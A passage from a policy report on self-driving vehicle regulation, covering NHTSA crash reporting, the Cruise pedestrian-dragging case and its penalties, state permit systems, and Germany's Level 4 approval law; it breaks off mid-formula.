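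Consumer Reports wants companies that are able to monitor their vehicles to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source and in any form, but this does not really address the Ford case, in which the company had not received the information at all. However, if the requirement applied only to companies with telemetry, a company could avoid it by leaving telemetry out. Requiring every new Level 2 car to send a basic crash alert would prevent this, though it would go well beyond a reporting order.

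### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The four invented companies below show how this affects the crash figures. A and B run robotaxis and learn of every crash. C and D sell Level 2 cars, and their miles include only those driven with the system engaged.

| Company | Miles | Reportable crashes | Share it learns of | Reports filed | Reports per million miles | True crashes per million miles |
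|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 million | 40 | 100% | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 million | 10 | 100% | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 50 million | 100 | 90% | 90 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| D | 50 million | 100 | 20% | 20 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Company A files four times as many reports as B, but its cars crash less than half as often per mile. Anyone who saw only the number of reports would rank the two companies in the wrong order, and accounting for miles driven corrects this. C's and D's cars are equally safe, but even per mile, D appears more than four times safer because it learns of so few of its crashes.

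Mileage is therefore most useful for robotaxis, whose operators know both their crash counts and their mileage. NHTSA still refused to require it. The agency describes the order as an early warning system, not a scorecard for comparing technologies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. A mileage figure might be costly for a Level 2 manufacturer with poor telemetry to produce, and misleading once published, but a robotaxi company already needs the figure to run its business and would only have to report one extra number a month.

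Two companies may report the same crash. The third amendment made this less common, but both may still have to file if they hold different information. NHTSA gives matching reports a shared incident number, but it can fail to match them if a vehicle identification number is wrong or missing. Companies have also confused the categories, recording a Level 2 system as an ADS or the reverse. Fewer minor crashes have had to be reported since June 2025, so a fall in the totals after that date would not show that the cars had improved.

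NHTSA does not independently verify the reports before publishing them. Some commenters asked it to, but the agency answered that verification would delay the first notice, which is most valuable while the evidence is fresh. It does check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

### Tesla's late reports

In 2025, NHTSA noticed that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. It opened an audit query, AQ25002, to find out why. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla on 25 September, lists 123 reports with potentially worrying delays.

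The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, so a late report is not necessarily a breach. The agency therefore asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash and when the first employee found out. Those dates could differ if, for example, a car sent crash data to Tesla's computers in March and nobody looked at them until August. Tesla would have difficulty arguing that it learned of that crash in August, because the order's definition counts information that a company has received in any form and specifically mentions vehicle reports.

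Faulty communication modules in the cars may explain some of the delays. Early information suggested that the modules had affected what Tesla received, and NHTSA asked for a history of system failures since August 2021. Tesla had given "Internal Data Process Review" as its source for some of the crashes, which might mean that it found them while checking its own records.

NHTSA also had allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged, and that Tesla might never have reported them. Missing reports are potentially more serious than late ones because the agency can spot a late report by comparing two dates on a form, but needs another source to discover a missing one.

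The maximum civil penalty for a late report grows with each day of delay. If all 123 reports were 60 days late in breach of the order, the daily amounts would total about $206 million, well over the legal cap. Cruise's small payment for incomplete reports suggests that a company may pay far less. Tesla's answers were due on 6 November 2025, and on 21 November it asked NHTSA to keep much of its initial response confidential. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an outcome.

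### What a company may keep from the public

NHTSA receives the full report and publishes most of it. It removes personal information and gives the date of the crash only as a month and year, so outsiders can see that a report was months late but not always whether it missed the five-day deadline. A company may also claim that three of its answers are confidential business information:

- the name of the version of the driving system in the vehicle;
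- whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain;
- the narrative, a written description of what happened.

To keep part of a narrative confidential, the company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. The agency's chief counsel then decides whether the claim is valid. The information stays hidden until then, so even a weak claim can keep it from the public for some time.

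These fields help outsiders work out why a car crashed. Without the software version, they cannot tell whether crashes became more common after an update. They also need the answer about the operational design domain to tell whether the system failed under conditions it was designed for or was operating outside them. The narrative may be the only account of what the car did. In October 2026, Lambert reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed a man* that Tesla had confirmed driver assistance was in use during a fatal crash but had redacted the crash data.

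Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but it objects to withholding the crash narrative. It argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. Other people on the road have not agreed to keep the company's information confidential.

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows the companies' side of the argument most clearly, although it concerns Tesla's answers in the audit query, not the three fields in a crash report. Tesla says the material would reveal how its software works, what data its cars record and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. It argues that competitors could use this information to improve their products without doing the work themselves, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear its brand. It asks for the material to be kept confidential permanently.

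The point about competitors is plausible for a description of Tesla's data systems, but much weaker for a yes-or-no answer about whether a car was inside its operational design domain. Fear of bad publicity is a poor reason for secrecy in a safety system, because accurate information about a dangerous product should affect its reputation.

The order is so specific about what companies may withhold partly because of a 2019 Supreme Court ruling. The Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA therefore states in the order that it gives no such assurance for anything outside the three fields. This makes it hard for a company to claim later that details such as the injuries or the type of road were confidential. An agency that decides what to publish only after the reports arrive is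 in a weaker position to reject such claims.

NHTSA says that federal law also prevents it from giving state governments the confidential material, so a state that wants to know what a robotaxi did before a local crash has to ask the company or collect its own reports. NHTSA would like its order to replace overlapping state requirements, and the carmakers' trade group wants a national database combined with a ban on separate state reporting. A single reporting system would save companies work, but states that license driverless services would lose a source of information unless they could see the full federal reports.

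### What the data made possible

The reports have led directly to at least one major investigation. NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in poor visibility after it found four reports of crashes in such conditions, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. Four reports were enough to show a possible pattern, though far too few to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA designed the order for this kind of use. The agency has not listed the other investigations that the reports informed, which makes it harder to answer the trade group's question about benefits.

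The order also provides the crash data researchers need to compare driverless cars with human drivers. They also need mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo's own researchers used both in the comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes in the federal reports with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities and on similar types of road.

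Besides the drop in injury crashes, they found statistically significant reductions in crashes with an airbag deployment and in crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest overall reduction came from collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of these collisions was 96 percent lower than the human benchmark for those causing an injury (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent lower for those setting off an airbag (76 to 98 percent). The researchers divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse.

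These effects are large enough that modest errors in the data would not remove them. If Waymo had missed half of its injury crashes at intersections, for example, its rate would still have been about 92 percent below the benchmark. Outside experts also examined the method in peer review. But Waymo employees carried out the study, and the company supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Outsiders can check some of the crashes against police records but have no similar way to check the mileage.

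The human benchmark is open to more dispute, as Walker Smith and Wansley noted. Police never hear about some crashes, including some with injuries, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Airbag deployments are a useful second measure because they depend less on whether somebody calls the police. The benchmark also depends on which humans are included, and the average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. A robotaxi that beats this average makes the roads safer if it replaces average driving, but it might compare less well with a sober, careful driver in a new car.

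The study's data end in January 2025 and cover little more than a quarter of the miles Waymo had driven by February 2026. They also predate Waymo's public service on freeways, where its cars later drove into closed construction lanes. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of how the system will handle construction zones at freeway speed.

Nobody can make the same comparison for a robotaxi company that keeps its mileage private. A company has an obvious reason to publish its mileage if its safety record is good and to withhold it if the record is poor. NHTSA can demand the figure in an investigation, but requiring companies to publish it regularly would let the public compare them before one gave the agency cause to investigate.

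## State permits for automated vehicles and the Cruise case

NHTSA can order a recall of a robotaxi's software, but the states decide whether the robotaxi may drive, so in most cases NHTSA has no licence to revoke. Some states use this power before a driverless car reaches the road, and others only afterwards. In October 2023 California used it to suspend Cruise's driverless permits, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

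### Three state models

Ahsan and colleagues compared the rules of nine states and the District of Columbia as they stood in January 2026 and sorted most of them into three groups.

| Model | Where | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with general law | Georgia, North Carolina | Meet federal standards and state traffic law, and register and insure the vehicle |
| Self-certification to a state office | Arizona, Washington | All of that, plus send the state a declaration and a plan for dealing with the police, and report crashes |
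| Permit before operation | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | All of that, plus wait for the state's permission |

Suppose a company wants to run twenty driverless vans. In North Carolina it can start once it has registered and insured them. In Arizona it must also send the transport department a written statement that the vans comply with federal law, will obey traffic law and can reach a safe condition if something fails. The department doesn't approve the statement, but it can later suspend or restrict the vans' registration. In California the company can't start until the state grants it a permit, which the state may refuse.

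The groups overlap. Ahsan and colleagues put Pennsylvania among the permit states, but their detailed table describes its system as self-certification with elaborate guidelines. A company there submits a safety management plan and proof of insurance, and its approval lasts indefinitely unless something important changes. Georgia and North Carolina also ask the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles comply with federal and state law, so they differ from Arizona mainly in what the company must send to officials and report afterwards. Two of the ten states, Michigan and Wyoming, fit no group. Michigan requires little beyond recognition by the state and proof of insurance, and Wyoming only encourages operators to notify the state that they are coming.

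Operators of automated vehicles in Texas did not need a state authorisation until 2026. The statute requiring one took effect on 1 September 2025, which Ahsan and colleagues give as the start of the requirement, but the state's motor vehicles department still had to write the rules for applications. Tesla therefore needed no state authorisation when it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat.

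### California's two agencies

California has the most demanding system of the ten. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees the vehicle and its operation, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousine firms, is responsible for the safety of passengers. A robotaxi company needs permits from both. It goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests its cars with a safety driver, under a DMV permit.
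2. It tests them with nobody at the wheel, under a second DMV permit.
3. It obtains a DMV deployment permit, which covers a stated operational design domain.
4. It obtains the CPUC permit that any charter carrier needs.
5. It applies to the CPUC to carry passengers without a driver and charge them.

For the last step, the company shows its DMV permit and at least 30 days of testing on California roads. It also writes and submits a description of its operational design domain, a plan for collisions and for working with the police, and a passenger safety plan. On 10 August 2023, when the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour, it found that both met the general rules for charter carriers and had submitted a passenger safety plan, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). An official can send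 back a vague plan but can't tell from a good one whether the car will perform as described.

The limits on a permit are easier to check. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise's first paid driverless service to run only on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Anyone who saw a driverless Cruise car pick up a passenger at noon would have known that something was wrong. The limits also kept the cars away from the busiest traffic while the company gained experience.

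In April 2026 the DMV replaced its rules. Manufacturers must now test cars for 50,000 miles in each phase and heavy vehicles for 500,000 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). They must also submit a safety case. The mileage requirement keeps out beginners but provides little evidence about rare events. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover 50,000 miles in just over four hours.

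The new rules also give the state some evidence that doesn't come from the company. Police can issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to CDLLife. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and a fire chief will know whether they did. Some provisions took effect immediately and others were to follow over the next few months. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis stayed the same.

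### The crash on 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

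The Cruise car probably could not have avoided the first impact by reacting faster once the pedestrian landed in its lane. The engineering firm Exponent calculated for Cruise that the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, about when she landed. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. But the Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car sped up slightly in the meantime. Its software tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian but did not account for a possible collision between them. A careful human driver who saw that collision in the next lane might have braked at once.

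The second movement was the more serious failure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car's detection system did not register the person underneath. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, and California requires a driverless car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a safe state, when something goes wrong. The car dragged her while pulling over to reach that state. An official who had read beforehand that Cruise's cars pull over after a collision would probably have approved of that behavior.

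### What Cruise told the authorities

A Cruise engineer posted news of the dragging in a company chat channel at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees had heard about it before the company briefed officials later that day. Officials learned different things depending on which meeting they attended.

| Officials | What they saw or heard on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
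| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging did not play | Later that day |
| California DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff say they played the full video with glitches; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco transport, fire and police officials | The full video, played several times | In the meeting |

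The San Francisco officials immediately noticed the second movement and asked about it. Cruise employees who were seeing the video for the first time in that meeting noticed it too. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the other briefings.

The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the day after the suspension. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors and more than 205,000 documents. The firm blames poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly said their car had caused the accident. They planned to play the video and let officials ask questions, so they did not point out the dragging themselves.

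Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That conclusion needs some caution, because the firm was working for the companies under investigation and did not interview any of the regulators. It could not determine from the presenter's computer which video the DMV had seen, and one Cruise employee who attended agreed with the DMV that Cruise had not played the full video. Two employees had heard that a colleague was relieved the officials hadn't noticed the dragging. Even so, the firm faulted Cruise, writing that the argument over which video it played is beside the point because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words.

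The written reports were worse, because internet problems could not explain why they omitted the dragging. NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left a paralegal to draft its reports, and neither the first, on 3 October, nor the update a week later mentioned the dragging. The paralegal told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about it when he filed the first report. Cruise included it on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account.

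Cruise did not file a narrative crash report with the DMV. The DMV has a form for such reports, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars running under a testing permit, and this car was running under a deployment permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, a company had to give the DMV a fuller crash report during testing than after it started carrying paying passengers.

### The suspension and the penalties

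On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit with immediate effect. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit that day. Cruise's authority from the CPUC to carry passengers in driverless cars lapsed automatically because it depended on the DMV's permission.

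Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The fines came much later than the suspension and were small by comparison.

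| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account of the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Two crash reports that left out the dragging |
| Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false record in a federal investigation |

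The three fines total about $2.1 million. By comparison, Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

The CPUC arrived at the $112,500 penalty by multiplying $7,500 a day by 15 days. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and raised its offer after a judge asked why it should not pay the larger sum. The maximum may have been higher than $112,500, the figure given in news reports. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which opened the case, also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counting separately, or $1.5 million over 15 days. Cruise could have contested that amount, because the law applies only where no other penalty is provided. The same ruling accused Cruise of misleading the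 public by claiming in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video.

San Francisco's transport agency asked the CPUC for an independent investigation. SFist reports that the commission declined and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report. The commission's analyst and Cruise's representative disagreed about whether the representative had offered to show her the video on 3 October. An independent inquiry could have questioned them both.

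NHTSA's *Consent Order* fined Cruise and required it to report every 90 days how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove in each postal district, what it had changed in the software, which traffic laws its cars had broken and how it decided whether to expand. These reports gave NHTSA the mileage figures that its crash-reporting order does not require.

In the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the agreement doesn't prove what any particular employee intended. But by then the CPUC had closed its own case, relying on Quinn Emanuel's more favorable account. The prosecutors credited Cruise for publishing its internal investigation and agreed not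 to pursue the charge if Cruise kept to the agreement for three years.

### What the permit added

Cruise had every permit California required when the crash happened, less than eight weeks after the CPUC had let the company charge for rides at any hour. The application covered plans, insurance and test driving, which were unlikely to reveal how the software would behave with a person under the car. A better review might have asked about this, and UL 4600, the safety-case standard, is supposed to prompt such questions. California now requires a safety case. But a safety case can address a situation only if somebody thinks of it, and Cruise's own engineers evidently had not dealt with this one.

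The permit was much more useful after the crash. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 October, two weeks after the crash, and would have had to establish a defect before it could order a recall. The DMV could suspend the permit first and require Cruise to prove that its cars were safe. Its order kept the cars off the road until Cruise showed that it had corrected the problems, and a request for a hearing did not delay the suspension. Before it would consider lifting the order, the DMV also wanted Cruise to answer questions about the cause of the crash, how the company had tested its changes, and why it had not shared complete data at first.

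The permit also made concealment riskier. The DMV may suspend a company for misrepresenting safety information, so a company that hides a bad crash can lose its whole business in the state. By contrast, a fine of $7,500 a day would hardly worry a company with thousands of employees.

California was fortunate to find out so soon, though. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. If Cruise had briefed only one regulator, and the video had frozen in that meeting, the cars might have stayed on the road longer. Having several agencies ask about the same crash was inefficient, but it allowed the DMV to catch the omission.

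The suspension also had legal force only in California. Cruise chose to stop elsewhere under heavy public pressure, but another company might have kept operating in a state that required no permit.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee at the wheel, and refused to apply for a testing permit. The California DMV revoked the registrations of the 16 cars a week later. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company.

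One of Uber's test cars, a Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, reported that the car's automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the operator to step in, but she was watching her phone.

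The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's weak safety culture, Uber's poor supervision of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and to explain how they would manage the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. In January 2026 Arizona still issued no approvals for driverless vehicles, according to Ahsan and colleagues.

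A California permit might not have saved Herzberg. California's rules required trained test drivers and regular reports on when those drivers took over, which might have exposed some of Uber's problems, but no official would have been in the car to see the operator looking at her phone. Arizona was also able to act without a permit system. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, faster than California later suspended Cruise, although Uber had already stopped testing before Ducey acted. But in 2023 California had a written procedure that stated the grounds for suspension and the conditions for getting the permit back, so suspension depended less on whether a governor wanted to intervene.

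Uber's case shows that a company can move its cars within days to escape a rule it dislikes, but not that most companies go wherever the rules are weakest. Uber itself obtained a California testing permit in March 2017. Waymo and Zoox have sought permission in California, and the lists Ahsan and colleagues compiled also show both in Washington and the District of Columbia. Wyoming has hardly any rules but has not become a centre for robotaxis, because a taxi company needs dense cities and passengers. Lax states are probably most attractive for testing, which doesn't need customers, and to companies that are not ready to meet a stricter state's conditions.

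### Level 2 systems fall outside the permit rules

Before it left San Francisco, Uber argued that it needed no permit because its cars still required a person to monitor them. It compared them with Teslas using Autopilot, whose owners needed no permit. The DMV rejected the comparison. Uber was developing cars to drive themselves, and an employee monitored them because that work was unfinished.

California's permit rules cover vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, as do Pennsylvania's rules. Those in Texas, Arizona and Washington cover only Levels 4 and 5. None of these states' rules cover Level 2, where the driver is legally in charge and the state has already licensed that driver. It would make little sense to require a separate testing permit from everyone who buys a car with lane-keeping.

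However, the level depends on what the manufacturer designs the system to do and what it tells people to do with it. In letters to the California DMV in 2020, Tesla said that the city-driving feature of Full Self-Driving was a Level 2 system because it could not recognise or respond to everything on the road. Tesla gave debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones as examples, and said that the driver had to supervise constantly.

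This is a fair description of a Level 2 system, but it oddly exempts a company that sells software with known gaps to ordinary customers and tells them to watch the road. A company that tests a Level 4 prototype with a trained employee at the wheel still needs a permit in California and must report to the DMV. The Autopilot investigation found that many such customers were not watching closely enough to prevent a crash.

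The classification can also determine what kind of taxi service a company may offer. In 2025 Tesla began selling rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with an employee in the driver's seat supervising the system. Tesla needed the CPUC's charter-carrier permit for this service, but none of the DMV's permits for automated vehicles. A passenger might see little difference from a robotaxi in testing. An attentive employee makes the rides safer, but the state has to rely on the company to keep employees attentive, much as Arizona relied on Uber.

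A state could close part of this gap without treating every driver-assistance feature as a robotaxi. For instance, it might require reports from any company that uses a Level 2 system to carry paying passengers. Such a company has a fleet, employees and trip records, so it could supply the information far more easily than a private owner.

### The dispute over federal preemption

Developers object that each state has its own rules. In a 2025 industry survey cited by Ahsan and colleagues, more than 93 percent of chief executives called a federal framework the most important step towards safe deployment. Kevin Vincent makes the case for one in *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* (2021). He describes a "patchwork" of state regulations in the absence of federal ones, and warns that uncertainty about the rules is holding back American developers while China sets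 national rules. Vincent was once NHTSA's chief counsel and later worked for electric-car makers, and the chip maker Intel supported the paper.

Trucks illustrate the complaint best. Until April 2026 California excluded automated vehicles of more than about 10,000 pounds from its programme. A driverless lorry could lawfully have crossed Arizona with a load for Los Angeles and then had to stop at the state line. Differences in paperwork are less dramatic, but a company that operates in ten states may have to write ten sets of plans, and hardly any state accepts another's approval. (Georgia does let in automated vehicles that are lawfully registered elsewhere.)

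State officials and their associations answered this argument in 2017, when Congress was considering the two bills that would have overridden some state rules. They said that states have always decided who may drive on their roads and should not lose that power before a federal rule exists to replace theirs. Vincent's own account supports the second point. He acknowledges that the federal standards leave driving decisions unregulated and that developers are free to ignore the industry's own safety standards. If Congress had struck down California's permit rules without replacing them, nobody could have suspended Cruise's permit in 2023, and its cars could have kept running while NHTSA continued its investigation.

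The present ban on differing state standards stops California from demanding shorter stopping distances than FMVSS No. 135 does, but it leaves states considerable freedom to regulate how software drives. A NHTSA driving standard could change that. Suppose NHTSA required an ADS to detect a pedestrian at 60 metres, and California refused a permit to a car that managed 65 because the DMV wanted 80. The company would say that California had set a different vehicle standard, while California would say that it was deciding whether a driver was good enough. Both descriptions would be accurate, since the software is both vehicle equipment and the driver.

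A compromise would leave the technical standard to NHTSA and let states keep the power to suspend an operator after a dangerous incident or a false report. Developers would have one set of tests to meet, and a state could take a company's cars off the road without waiting for a federal defect investigation. The grounds for suspension would matter a lot, because a state that could suspend an operator for any reason could use that power to enforce its own technical standard.

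Several states deny cities the control over automated vehicles that they want for themselves. Texas, Pennsylvania, Arizona, Washington and North Carolina all forbid local governments to regulate the vehicles, and California gives them very little say. San Francisco had opposed the expansion of robotaxi service in August 2023. Its officials saw the full video of the dragging the day after the crash, but they had no power to suspend Cruise's permit.

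## Germany's Level 4 law: approval before operation

Germany has adopted much of what American supporters of prior approval ask for. In 2021 it amended its Road Traffic Act (StVG, sections 1d to 1l) to let Level 4 vehicles use public roads without a driver, but only after a federal authority has examined the vehicle and a state authority has approved the streets it will use. The detailed rules are in an ordinance by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), which took effect on 1 July 2022. On 27 April 2026, no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The law therefore has no safety record yet, but its text sets out in detail what an authority can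 make a company prove about driving software and where the authority still has to rely on the company.

### Three permissions for one shuttle

Suppose a town's bus company wants to run six driverless shuttles between the railway station and a hospital.

The shuttle's maker first needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, the KBA. It submits an operating manual, a functional description, a safety concept, an IT security concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. It also declares that the shuttle meets the ordinance's technical requirements and will keep meeting them as its parts wear. The KBA checks the documents and must test the vehicle in real traffic, though it can hire an outside technical service to do this work. It examines IT security together with the federal cybersecurity agency, using a vehicle the maker provides free of charge.

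Next, the bus company needs approval for its operating area. As the vehicles' owner, it draws the route on a digital map and applies to the authority its state has designated. The authority must find that the shuttle can handle the route according to its operating permit, that the roads have whatever the vehicle needs, and that the service will not put people at considerably greater risk than ordinary local traffic does. It must consult the town but does not need its agreement, and it can ban passengers for an initial period. If the hospital were across a state border, both states would have to decide.

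Finally, the company registers the shuttles, which requires the two approvals and insurance. The registration document records the approved area. If the approval for that area lapses, the company must take the shuttles out of service immediately.

The area approval addresses the objection that London and Danks illustrated with a delivery truck, which may be safe on a few fixed routes but unsafe elsewhere in the city. A second town could buy the same shuttle without asking the KBA to examine it again, but it would have to show that the shuttle could operate safely on the town's streets.

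The KBA must revoke an operating permit if the manufacturer gave a false or incomplete declaration, withheld essential data, or changed the vehicle without approval so that it no longer qualifies. It must also revoke the permit if it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. Read literally, that condition would cover every vehicle, so its effect depends heavily on how the KBA applies it. The KBA can suspend a permit while it investigates a reasonable suspicion. NHTSA generally has to establish a defect before it can order a recall, so the KBA's power is closer to the one California used against Cruise, but it applies nationwide.

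### The technical supervisor and the owner

Every Level 4 vehicle in Germany must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre. Suppose a delivery van blocks a shuttle's lane and the only way past is over a solid white line. The shuttle may not break traffic law on its own. It stops in a safe place, switches on its hazard lights and sends the supervisor data about the scene and possible manoeuvres. The supervisor can approve one, but the shuttle then checks it and must refuse if it would endanger anyone. Approving a manoeuvre is not remote steering, which Germany regulates under a separate 2025 ordinance.

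The supervisor needs a degree or a technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for the vehicle's class and a clean enough record. Other staff can help if they have three years' experience in the transport or vehicle sector, train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical exam that includes simulated breakdowns. By contrast, AAMVA, the association of licensing agencies, asked only that remote operators in the United States hold proper driving credentials.

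Companies told the Fraunhofer IAO research institute that the German requirements were too high, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. They have a point about the blocked lane, which an experienced bus driver could probably judge as well as an engineer. But the supervisor also has to find out why a vehicle stopped before letting it continue, and an engineer is more useful for that. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the vehicle manually until somebody has fixed it.

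These rules would not necessarily have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. A German vehicle without ordinary driving controls may leave its "risk-minimal state" only when the supervisor tells it to, but the Act defines that state as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Software could treat a stop in a traffic lane as not meeting that definition and pull over without the supervisor's instruction, much as Cruise's did.

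As the owner, the bus company must also test-drive every shuttle each day before service and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. It must fully inspect each shuttle every 90 days and present it for an official roadworthiness test every six months. According to the estimate in the 2021 bill, printed by Deutscher Bundestag, the law would cost commercial owners about €10.5 million a year and makers only about €300,000.

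The owner is also liable for injuries and damage without being at fault, and a software failure generally does not remove that liability. An injured pedestrian can claim directly from the owner's insurer without proving a software fault, up to €10 million for personal injury, twice the usual limit. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, but Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that such claims often fail because insurers have limited access to the system's data and cannot prove what went wrong in the software. The maker may therefore bear little of the cost.

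### Data and access to the software

The vehicle must store its position, the times at which automated driving was switched on or off, and other data when there is an event such as a crash, a near-crash or an intervention by the technical supervisor. NHTSA decided not to collect reports of near-misses because of the extra work for companies. Germany reduces that work by having the vehicle record them automatically.

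In some situations the vehicle must send the data directly to the authority over a mobile network. That could matter after a crash like Cruise's, because a recording of the car's movements would have shown that it stopped and then moved again, though officials would still have had to review it.

Under the ordinance, only the KBA and the authority responsible for the operating area may use the stored data, and only to check compliance with the approvals. This protects passengers' privacy, but crash victims and researchers benefit from the data only indirectly. Insurers are unsure how far data protection law lets them see the data, which can delay payments.

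The KBA can also demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms. This access would help it find a hidden instruction or establish which version a vehicle was running, but would help less in predicting how a neural network will drive. Ullrich and colleagues explain that such a system imitates behaviour in its training data without anyone writing down the relationships it relies on, so engineers cannot analyse it as they would conventional software. The KBA would learn more about how the software reacts to a child on a scooter by running it on many such scenes.

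### How much still depends on the maker

Germany requires the manufacturer to declare that its driving software drives well and the KBA to test whether it does, whereas in the United States nobody has to certify this. For some manoeuvres, the German ordinance sets a numerical pass mark.

One of them concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to impact, at the moment the other vehicle enters its lane, is longer than

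T = v/(2a) + b/2 + r,

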